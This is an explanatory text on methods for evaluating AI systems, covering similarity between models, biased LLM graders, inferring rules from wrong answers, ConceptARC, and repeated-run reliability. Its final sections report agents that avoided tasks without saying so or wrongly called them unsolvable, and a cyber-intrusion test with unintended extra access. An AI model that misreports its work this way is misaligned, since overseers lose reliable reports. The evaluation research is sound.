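Error consistency suited comparisons between networks and people, but it discards information that matters for language models. If two models answer a four-option question wrongly, one choosing B and the other C, κ counts this as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, CAPA, that counts it as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that gives B 51% and C 49% counts as close to one that gives C 51% and B 49%.

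For each item, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The observed agreement is the average over all J items:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{o} p_{1j}(o)\,p_{2j}(o)$$

The expected agreement assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every item has m options, then

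$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

The final step is the same as for κ. The two systems in the earlier example were both right on 75 items and both wrong on 15. If they were fully confident and had four options per item, their expected agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they chose the same wrong answer on 12 of the 15 shared errors, the observed agreement would be 0.87 and CAPA about 0.63. If they chose the same wrong answer on only five, CAPA would be 0.42. Error consistency is 0.69 in both cases.

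A drawback of using probabilities is that CAPA can be zero even for identical models. This happens if both give 80% to the right answer on every two-option item, because their observed and expected agreement are then both 0.68. If both became more certain, CAPA could rise without any change in the answers they favour.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five bands by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. The models' growing confidence might explain some of the rise, but they found consistent trends with other measures of similarity.

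Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure that does not use probabilities. Whenever two models were both wrong, they checked whether the models had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
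| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for shared developers and, on Hugging Face, for shared architecture and similar size. In an extreme case on HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

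Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one wrong option attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models will choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Faulty answer keys could also produce part of the trend with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such items make up a growing share of apparent errors as models make fewer real ones.

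The paper also found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. The questions themselves are a less likely explanation for this result, since every pair of models on a leaderboard answered the same ones.

### Why a vote helps less than it should

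Developers sometimes put the same question to several models and take the majority answer. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The vote corrects one model's error only when the other two are right, so shared errors reduce the gain.

Suppose that three models are each right 80% of the time, that they all succeed or fail together on 69% of the items, and that their results are unrelated on the rest. Each pair then has a κ of 0.69, and the majority is right only 83% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the majority's accuracy above 0.69 × 80% + 31%, or about 86%, even if the vote were always right on the remaining 31% of items. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that, for this reason, groups of CNNs might be less effective than people hoped, and Goel and colleagues extend the warning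 to juries of language models. Neither study measured how much accuracy such a vote loses.

Kim and colleagues simulated firms using different language models to screen the same job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each firm would interview the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case good recruiters would also have rejected them.

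A second simulation complicates the case for diversity. The researchers used human ratings of some of the applicants to check how often the best of them found a job when each firm could hire only one person. Among the arrangements with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models were more alike than randomly selected ones. In this market, the gain from more accurate models was larger than the loss from their similarity.

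### Models that grade other models

Shared errors cause a different problem when one language model marks another's work. In the simplest arrangement, the grader answers each question itself and marks any matching answer as correct. It then makes two kinds of mistake. It gives credit when both models choose the same wrong answer, and it withholds credit when the other model is right and the grader is wrong. The reported accuracy is therefore

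$$\text{true accuracy} + \text{same wrong answer} - \text{right answer that the grader missed}$$

with every term a share of all the items. Suppose a grader gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks two models:

| | Truly right | Same wrong answer as grader | Right where grader is wrong | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 9 | 5 | 64 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 3 | 15 | 78 |

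The 30-point difference between the models shrinks to 14 points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models as graders. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Such graders are therefore least suitable for measuring models stronger than themselves.

In practice, graders more often read a written answer and decide whether it is correct. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine graders and 39 models on 8,707 questions, without showing the graders the answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to the grader. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions,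 Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, so the grader had ranked them in the wrong order.

Across all graders, the correlation between a model's similarity to the grader and the mark the grader gave it averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because capable models resemble capable graders and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. They note that this does not prove similarity causes the higher marks. To prove that, they would need to make a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable, and nobody yet has a good way to do so.

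Models from different companies also share errors, so choosing a grader from another company is only a partial safeguard. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each grader's marks against verified answers for every model it grades, because the size and even the direction of the grader's error can differ between models.

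## Working out which rule produced the answers

A wrong answer can be a clue to how someone reached it. A child who writes 52 − 38 = 26 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 2 from 8 and 3 from 5. The same habit gives the right answer to 58 − 32, where the smaller digits are already at the bottom. If half the problems on a test need borrowing, she will score 50%. A child who understands borrowing but is very careless might score the same. One lesson on borrowing could correct the first child's errors but wouldn't help the second child.

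### Bugs in children's arithmetic

In the 1970s, researchers at the American technology firm Bolt Beranek and Newman began to treat such errors as programmers treat faulty code. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) presented a system designed to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, not just identify it. The system represents a misconception as a "bug", a small change to the correct procedure.

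*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, an earlier report by the same group (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes a pupil whose teacher had thought for much of a school year that his answers were random. His answer to 923 + 481 was 114. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit. So he wrote 4 for 3 + 1, 1 for 2 + 8, and 1 for 9 + 4. He made the same mistake in a word problem about a family's car journey, where he correctly worked out that he had to add 2,975 and 1,828 but got 3,191. The teacher saw only the final answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

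In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) required anyone who says that a pupil has a certain bug to predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. The bug must also account for a whole test. They distinguished bugs from slips, in which a pupil does something unintended. By then the group had analysed the work of thousands of pupils and was finding few new bugs.

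They also tried to explain why children develop these bugs and not others. A pupil with an incomplete procedure reaches a step that seems impossible, such as taking one from a zero, and improvises a way round it. They argued that a good theory must generate all the bugs children show and none of the absurd ones that experts agree no child would show. The second requirement is essential because a researcher who can invent rules freely can find one to fit any set of answers.

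Many children's errors do not fit any known bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992; a different Burton) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. These children may slip often, switch between rules, or follow a rule missing from the program's catalogue.

### Choosing items on which rival rules disagree

The psychologist Robert Siegler instead designed test items so that different rules would lead to different answers. In studies published in 1976 and 1981, he used a balance scale with weights placed at various distances on either side of its centre. Children said whether the scale would tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

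Siegler proposed four rules of increasing complexity. A child using Rule I considers only the weights. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both and has to guess when they point in opposite directions. Rule IV is the correct method. The rules lead to these success rates on six types of problem, if a guess is right one time in three:

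| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and distances | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the weights differ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the distances differ | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side goes down | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, side with greater distance goes down | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, scale stays level | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
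| Average | 50% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

Children using Rules II and III have the same average score, although they think about the problem differently. A child who advances from Rule II to Rule III gets worse at one type of problem, falling from 100% to 33%, so the advance would look like a decline on a test made up only of that type.

The method can detect only rules that its designer thought of. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* reports a study of high-school students that allowed for further rules, including adding weight and distance instead of multiplying them. The study found that the students in Siegler's Rule III group did not all answer in the same way. Adding often gives the right answer. With three weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, adding gives 5 against 6 and multiplying gives 6 against 8, so both predict that the right side will go down. A tester could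 distinguish the two rules by putting one weight at distance 6 on the left and three at distance 3 on the right. Adding then predicts left (7 against 6), and multiplying predicts right (6 against 9).

Siegler also needed a cut-off for how closely a child's answers had to match a rule. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) criticises his cut-off as arbitrary and proposes using the answers themselves to estimate how many groups of children there are and how each group tends to answer. *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)* (Filion and Sirois, 2021) objects that the approach ignores some perceptual properties of the task, which might affect children's errors even if their understanding is the same.

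### One child, several strategies

Siegler later found a problem with assigning each child a single rule. Psychologists had long believed that six- to eight-year-olds add small numbers by counting up from the larger one. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, the time taken should rise steadily with the smaller number, and in many studies it did.

*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) summarises a 1987 study in which Siegler recorded children's solution times and asked them how they had solved each problem. The average times followed the expected pattern, so an analysis of times alone would have confirmed the theory. But the children described five strategies, most children used at least three, and they reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. When Siegler split the data by reported strategy, the theory explained 86% of the variation in times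 on the trials where children reported counting up from the larger number, and less than 40% for any other strategy. The averages probably hid the other strategies because some, such as counting from one, also take longer when the smaller number is larger.

The split also helps check what the children said. If they had invented their descriptions, dividing the trials by those descriptions should not have improved the fit so much. In a later study by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, however, some young children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number.

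That study also shows that the choice of problems can affect children's strategies, so children may learn a new strategy from a test designed to reveal the one they already use. After the children had practised for some time, the researchers gave them problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one but easy by counting up from 24. Within two sessions, counting up from the larger number rose from 15% to 65% of the trials that involved counting.

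### Comparing rules by their fit to the answers

These studies suggest a general procedure that can also be applied to AI systems. Evaluators list the plausible rules, work out the answer each rule would give to each item, and choose items on which those answers differ. Then they collect the system's responses and compare how well each rule accounts for them.

Suppose the candidates for a pupil's subtraction are the correct method, taking the smaller digit from the larger, and borrowing ten without reducing the next column:

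| Problem | Correct method | Smaller from larger | Borrowing without reducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 32 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 70 − 25 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 24 |
| 81 − 47 | 34 | 46 | 44 |

All three rules give the same answer to the first problem. The second can show that the pupil has a bug, but not which one. The last two distinguish all three rules, but only if the tester keeps the written answers. If the tester records only whether each answer was right, the two bugs produce identical rows in the response matrix, because both get the first problem right and the other three wrong.

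Because people and models also make slips, a single mismatch should not rule out a rule. A simple way to allow for slips is to assume that the pupil gives the rule's answer with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise gives one of m other answers at random:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{rule}) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if the answer matches the rule}\\ \varepsilon/m & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

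Suppose slips occur 10% of the time and are spread evenly over 20 possible answers, so each has probability 0.005. The pupil answers 26, 55, 26 and 46. If she takes the smaller digit from the larger, the probability of these answers is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. If she borrows without reducing, two of the answers match and two do not, so the probability is $0.9^2 \times 0.005^2$, or about 0.00002. The first bug makes her answers about 32,000 times as probable as the second does, entirely because of the two problems on which the bugs predict different answers.

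For a pupil who switches between rules, the probability of an answer is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r \pi_r\,P(\text{answer}\mid r)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the share of problems on which the pupil uses rule r. Adding another rule to this mixture can never worsen its best fit, so evaluators should check whether the extra rule also improves predictions of answers left out of the fitting. Even then, the best rule on the list may only resemble the one the pupil uses.

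### A shortcut in early language models

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen applied this reasoning to language models in 2019, four years before the cipher study that McCoy led. They studied a standard task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first guarantees that the second is true. Models such as BERT, released by Google in 2018, did well on it. The researchers suspected that the models were taking a shortcut by answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

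On ordinary test items, this shortcut usually gives the right answer. The team therefore built a test called HANS, in which the shortcut works on half the items and fails on the other half. For example, the shortcut fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" even though it contains every word of that sentence. The test also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut, which apply only when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete phrase within it.

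The models were right on nearly all the items where the shortcut worked and wrong on most of those where it failed. A general bias towards answering yes cannot explain this, because they rejected most of the false inferences on ordinary items. When the researchers added sentences like those in HANS to the training data, the models did much better. This suggests that the models adopted the shortcut because little in their original training data contradicted it.

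### ConceptARC and the rules that models state

Newer models can also describe the rule they are using, as Siegler's children did. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) compares such descriptions with the models' answers on ConceptARC. This set of visual puzzles resembles ARC, François Chollet's 2019 benchmark for abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

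ConceptARC covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) found that GPT-4 solved 33% of the tasks when given three guesses at each, compared with 91% for people. They scored only the grids, but noticed that the version of GPT-4 that could read images sometimes described the right grid but gave a wrong rule, or found the right rule but described the wrong grid.

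Beger and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received the tasks either as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. In some conditions it could also write and run Python programs. It had one attempt at each task and had to give a finished grid and a rule in words, and the researchers scored both. For comparison, they used data from an earlier study in which people solved the same tasks as images.

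The team sorted the rules into three categories. An intended rule captures the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples. In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number representing their colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit all the examples, so it counted as unintended, but it produced a wrong grid. The rule o3 gave was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples.

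In another task, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occurred least often and return the second smallest. This produced the right grid only because of which digits happened to stand for the colours.

### Where accuracy was too generous and where it was too harsh

Working from text without tools, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73.0% for people. It gave an intended rule for 68.4% of its correct grids, an unintended rule for 22.4% and an incorrect rule for 9.2%. On images, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right without tools and 29.2% with them.

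Combining the published percentages for right and wrong grids gives the share of all 480 tasks on which a model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right:

| Model and input | Right grid | Intended rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 54.6% | 52.7% |
| o3, text, with tools | 75.6% | 57.3% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text, with tools | 60.4% | 46.0% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text, with tools | 55.0% | 57.5% | 44.2% |
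| o3, images | 5.6% | 30.4% | 3.1% |
| o3, images, with tools | 29.2% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images, with tools | 5.8% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images, with tools | 6.9% | 14.4% | 4.0% |

If stating the intended rule is a fair sign of competence, accuracy overstates the competence of o3 and Gemini by 14 to 23 percentage points on text tasks and understates the competence of all three models on image tasks. Without tools, o3 identified the intended rule for about 30% of the image tasks but produced the right grid for fewer than 6%. Many of its mistakes were visual, such as misjudging the size of a grid or putting an object slightly out of place.

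Claude is an exception to the general claim that accuracy on text overstates competence. With tools, its accuracy was 20 points lower than o3's, yet it stated the intended rule about as often. Its accuracy nearly equals its share of intended rules only because it produced about as many right grids without the intended rule as wrong grids with it. Some of those wrong grids had only formatting errors. When the researchers accepted grids in other layouts, Claude's accuracy on text rose from 55.0% to 59.2% with tools, and from 60.2% to 72.5% without them.

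A smaller experiment produced a similar result. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, as text and without tools. Accuracy was 74% for o3, 69% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, but their shares of intended rules were closer, at 60%, 56% and 59% respectively. On this evidence, o3 was better at producing the grid but not clearly better at finding the concept.

Beger and colleagues stress that an unintended rule is not an error in itself, since it fits every example the model was shown. But it may fail on the next grid. Based on the published figures for o3 on text with tools, about 96% of its intended rules came with a correct grid, compared with about 55% of its unintended rules and 35% of its incorrect ones. Some of this difference may arise because models resort to odd rules on harder tasks, but one would also expect it if many unintended rules fit the examples only by coincidence.

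### How far to trust a stated rule

Models, like children, may describe a method they did not use. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it. After excluding missing or badly formatted grids and unclear rules, they found a match in more than 90% of the remaining cases for every model, and in 98% for o3 on text.

Such a match is stronger evidence when the grid is wrong. Several rules could have produced a correct grid, and the model may have found the answer one way and described another. But a grid can be wrong in a great many ways, so an unrelated rule is unlikely to lead to exactly the wrong grid the model produced. Brown and VanLehn wanted to predict the digits of wrong answers for the same reason. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, Melanie Mitchell, a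 member of the ConceptARC team, calls stated rules only a first approximation to an explanation of why a model gave its answer.

Changing the input is a more direct test. If models rely on the digits that stand for colours, replacing those digits with arbitrary symbols should lower their scores. Beger and colleagues tried this with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles and a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. In two runs on the original puzzles, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On the harder set, it fell from 22.5% to 17% and from 23.5% to 13.5%. They call the experiment preliminary and suggest that training had fitted the model too closely to the usual digit code.

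The drop shows that the code matters, but it does not show that the model was using the order or size of the numbers. The model may have been trained on more grids of digits than grids of punctuation marks. A better control would keep the digits but change which colour each one stands for. The grids would be just as familiar, and the change would affect only rules based on the digits' values.

Sorting the rules also involves judgement. Four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70. This is good but leaves room for dispute about whether some rules count as concepts or shortcuts.

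The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between models. About 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27% for o3 on text with tools, but for another 19% of people's correct grids the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had found the intended rule, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since 91% of the human rules that could be classified were intended ones. The earlier study also collected no rules for people's wrong grids, so nobody can say how often people found the concept but made a mistake in drawing it.

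### Ten test grids for every rule

With only one test grid, a wrong rule can produce the right answer by luck. In one ConceptARC task, the examples showed that the answer had to be a light blue line either at the top or on the right, so a model that had missed the concept would still be right about half the time. Testing the same rule on more grids makes this less likely.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptARC-100, a larger set with 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Each task has three examples and ten test grids, all generated by a short program that defines the rule. The researchers checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples were ambiguous.

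The researchers tested models with publicly available weights. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right on average. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%. They conclude that models often fail to consistently apply the rule they have inferred.

If the model had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would solve all ten on about 1% of tasks. If it either found the rule and applied it perfectly or failed on every grid, it would solve all ten on 63.5% of tasks. The actual figure of 23% lies between these, so success depended strongly, but not completely, on the task. Failing one grid in ten doesn't prove that the model had the wrong rule. A model that had the right rule for every task but made random errors on 10% of its grids would solve all ten on only about 35% of tasks.

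The wrong grids could help decide between these explanations. If a single unintended rule predicts all ten of a model's answers, including the wrong ones, the model probably followed that rule. If the wrong grids differ from the right ones by only a few scattered cells, the errors are more likely to be slips. Because a program defines each task in ConceptARC-100, researchers could write programs for rival rules and generate extra grids for which those rules give different answers.

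One experiment by Mondorf and colleagues suggests that three examples can leave too many rules possible, at least for a small network trained from scratch on these tasks. The network solved all ten test grids on 2% of tasks when given three examples per task, and on 58% when given 24. That 58% is higher than any large model's score, but the comparison is not fair because the large models saw only three examples.

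The team also looked inside the models for signs of shared concepts. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it read the examples for each task, then measured how often two tasks of the same kind produced more similar activity than two of different kinds. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time. At the layer of the network where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73% for tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. It was 64.5% for tasks with the same ConceptARC concept and 58% for tasks that selected objects in the same way.

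Visual similarity explained little of the grouping by operation, which fell only to 72% when the researchers compared tasks with similar-looking grids. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general representation of what to do to an object, and a less general one of how to choose the object. That would fit some of the unintended rules in the earlier study, in which a model made the right kind of change but chose the objects by their colour number. The link is speculative, since the studies tested different models. The finding is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether its answers changed.

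### When the task hides the ability

A wrong answer can also come from a task demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Developmental psychologists have argued about this for decades. Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers replied that babies may know this but forget to search, or be unable to coordinate the movements.

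Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank made the same argument about language models in 2024. They compared harder and easier ways of testing the same knowledge, such as the direct questions and probability comparisons from the dispute over grammar judgements. Models did worse on analogies, reasoning problems, word prediction and grammar when the test placed more extra demands on them. The gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training data.

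Extra demands can therefore exaggerate the differences between models. Suppose a small model knows enough to answer 70% of the items and a large one 75%, and that the small model manages the answer format 60% of the time and the large one 98%. If success requires both the knowledge and the format, they will score 42% and 73.5%. The gap between their scores is 31.5 percentage points, although their knowledge differs by only 5.

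Anyone can blame a failure on the format, so this argument needs evidence that the system succeeds once the extra demand is removed, and that the easier version does not give away the answer. The results for o3 on images meet only part of that standard. Its stated rules show that it often understood tasks it could not complete. But even with tools, o3 failed to state the intended rule on 60% of the tasks, so drawing the grid was not its only difficulty. It may also have misread the examples.

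In a 2020 article on performance and competence, Chaz Firestone proposed three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give machines human limitations, give people the limitations of machines, or adapt the task so that it makes similar demands on both. The ConceptARC comparison does none of these. People saw coloured grids and filled in their answers with an editing tool, while o3 read and typed digits, scoring 77.1%. Giving people the number grids would show whether they also use shortcuts based on the numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that their target is the assumption that a high score on the usual text version demonstrates humanlike abstraction, and their evidence against it does not depend on how people would do.

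The results for individual concepts also suggest that the answer format affects accuracy. The answer to a counting task is often just a short row or column, and o3, using text and tools, got 80% of these tasks right, compared with 61% for people. "Clean up" tasks require removing stray marks and reproducing the rest of the grid, and o3 got 47% of them right, compared with 89% for people. The researchers see this as a sign that models struggle to produce complex grids. However, of the models' rules that fitted the examples, about half were unintended in clean-up tasks, compared with about 30% across all concepts, so the models also seem to have had trouble finding the concept. Asking them to list only the cells that change would remove most of the copying and show how much of the gap remains.

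## Repeated runs, transcripts and unexpected kinds of failure

Many benchmark scores come from a single attempt at each item, so evaluators cannot use them to distinguish a system that always solves the same items from one that solves each item only some of the time. Someone who gives a system the same job every day would soon notice the difference, and evaluators can measure it by running every item several times.

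### Success once and success every time

Suppose a system has the same chance p of solving an item in every run, and the runs are independent. Its chances of succeeding in at least one of k runs, and in all k of them, are

$$P(\text{at least one of } k) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k) = p^k$$

Researchers call the averages of these chances over all the items pass@k and pass^k. Here they are for three invented systems and five runs:

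| | What the system solves | Accuracy | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% of items always, the rest never | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| System B | Every item 70% of the time | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| System C | Half the items always, the other half 40% of the time | 70% | 96% | 51% |

A and B are the two extremes. Any system with 70% accuracy solves between 17% and 70% of items in all five runs, so raising the accuracy to the fifth power gives the lowest possible figure.

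Pass@k suits tasks where success is easy to check, such as writing code that comes with tests. Without such a check, a user with five answers can't tell which is right, so the score overstates how useful the system is. Pass@k also suits tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker can keep trying. Pass^k is better for a customer-service agent that handles the same request many times with nobody checking.

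Estimating pass^k takes some care. If a system solves an item in 7 runs out of 10, the obvious estimate for five runs is 0.7⁵, or 17%. This is too high on average, because raising an estimate to the fifth power magnifies errors on the high side more than errors on the low side. A better method counts the ways of picking five of the ten runs. There are 252, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 8.3%. With s successes in n runs, the formula is

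$$\widehat{P}(\text{all } k) = \binom{s}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Repeating a single difficult task can also be informative. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents had to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 95% confidence, twelve successes in a row rule out a success rate below about 78%, but they are little guide to how the model would do on other networks. A set-up error had also given the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

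### How consistent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran as an agent five times on every task. The tasks were the 165 in the GAIA benchmark, which the HiBayES team also used, and 26 customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The researchers left out another 24 τ-bench tasks in which an earlier study had found errors.

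Their measure of outcome consistency starts from $\hat p_t$, the share of runs in which the agent solved task t, and averages over all T tasks:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl[\,1-4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)\,\bigr]$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always or never solves it. With five runs, a four-to-one split adds 0.36 and a three-to-two split adds 0.04. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. The researchers attribute the remaining variation in the models run at temperature zero to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers.

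On this measure, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true consistency is zero. More seriously, an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. But smaller models probably also have more tasks that they never solve, and each of those raises their consistency score. Pass^k does not have this problem, because a task that an agent always fails adds nothing to it.

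The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. They mostly coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded.

Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Because the score is an average, it hides some progress. Recent models are noticeably better at stating how likely they are to be right. The researchers left safety out of the score because averaging would hide a rare but catastrophic action. They used only one agent set-up per benchmark. They also used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little.

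### From a few transcripts to thousands

An agent's results vary between repeated runs, and the transcripts can show why. In AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, agents built on nine models made 6,390 attempts at 71 security puzzles. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, writing that they were unsolvable with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to use one in every turn.

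None of these failures shows that a model lacks the skill to solve the puzzles. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs and refuses in a tenth, it succeeds in about 56% of the runs where it tries. That would also be its success rate without refusals, provided that it refuses hard and easy puzzles equally often.

To count such failures, researchers have to sort transcripts into categories, which social scientists call coding. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this, using an example in which agents had scored unexpectedly low on 40 security tasks. It recommends starting by reading a varied sample of transcripts, including suspiciously quick successes, runs that nearly reached a limit, and runs by agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In the example, some agents had declined key steps as too dangerous. A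 search for words such as "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed those that were worded differently.

They therefore drafted four categories. An agent could try in earnest, refuse at some point but still make progress, avoid the task without saying so, or refuse throughout. The labels apply to whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

The next step is for two or more people to label the same sample independently, without knowing what result the researchers expect. A chance-corrected measure such as κ shows how well they agree, and their disagreements show which definitions need to be more precise. Dubois and colleagues accept a single careful judge for objective features, and one researcher labelled the refusals in their example. One judge may be too few for refusals, since reasonable people could disagree about whether an agent was avoiding a task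 or was just bad at it.

A language model can then apply the definitions to thousands of transcripts. It needs precise instructions, because it may sometimes continue the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, or report things that aren't in the transcript. Asking the model for the relevant passage reduces false reports and makes them easier to check.

The check should cover transcripts that the model did not flag as well as those it did. Suppose it flags 100 transcripts out of 1,000 as refusals. People read 50 of these and confirm 40, so about 80 of the 100 are probably real. They also read 90 of the 900 unflagged transcripts and find three refusals, which suggests that the model missed about 30. That gives an estimated total of 110 refusals, of which the model found about 73%. With only three refusals found in the sample of 90, however, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere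 from 6 to 85. Finding a rare failure reliably may therefore take more human reading than the automatic search seemed to save. Dubois and colleagues also advise repeating the check whenever the grading model changes.

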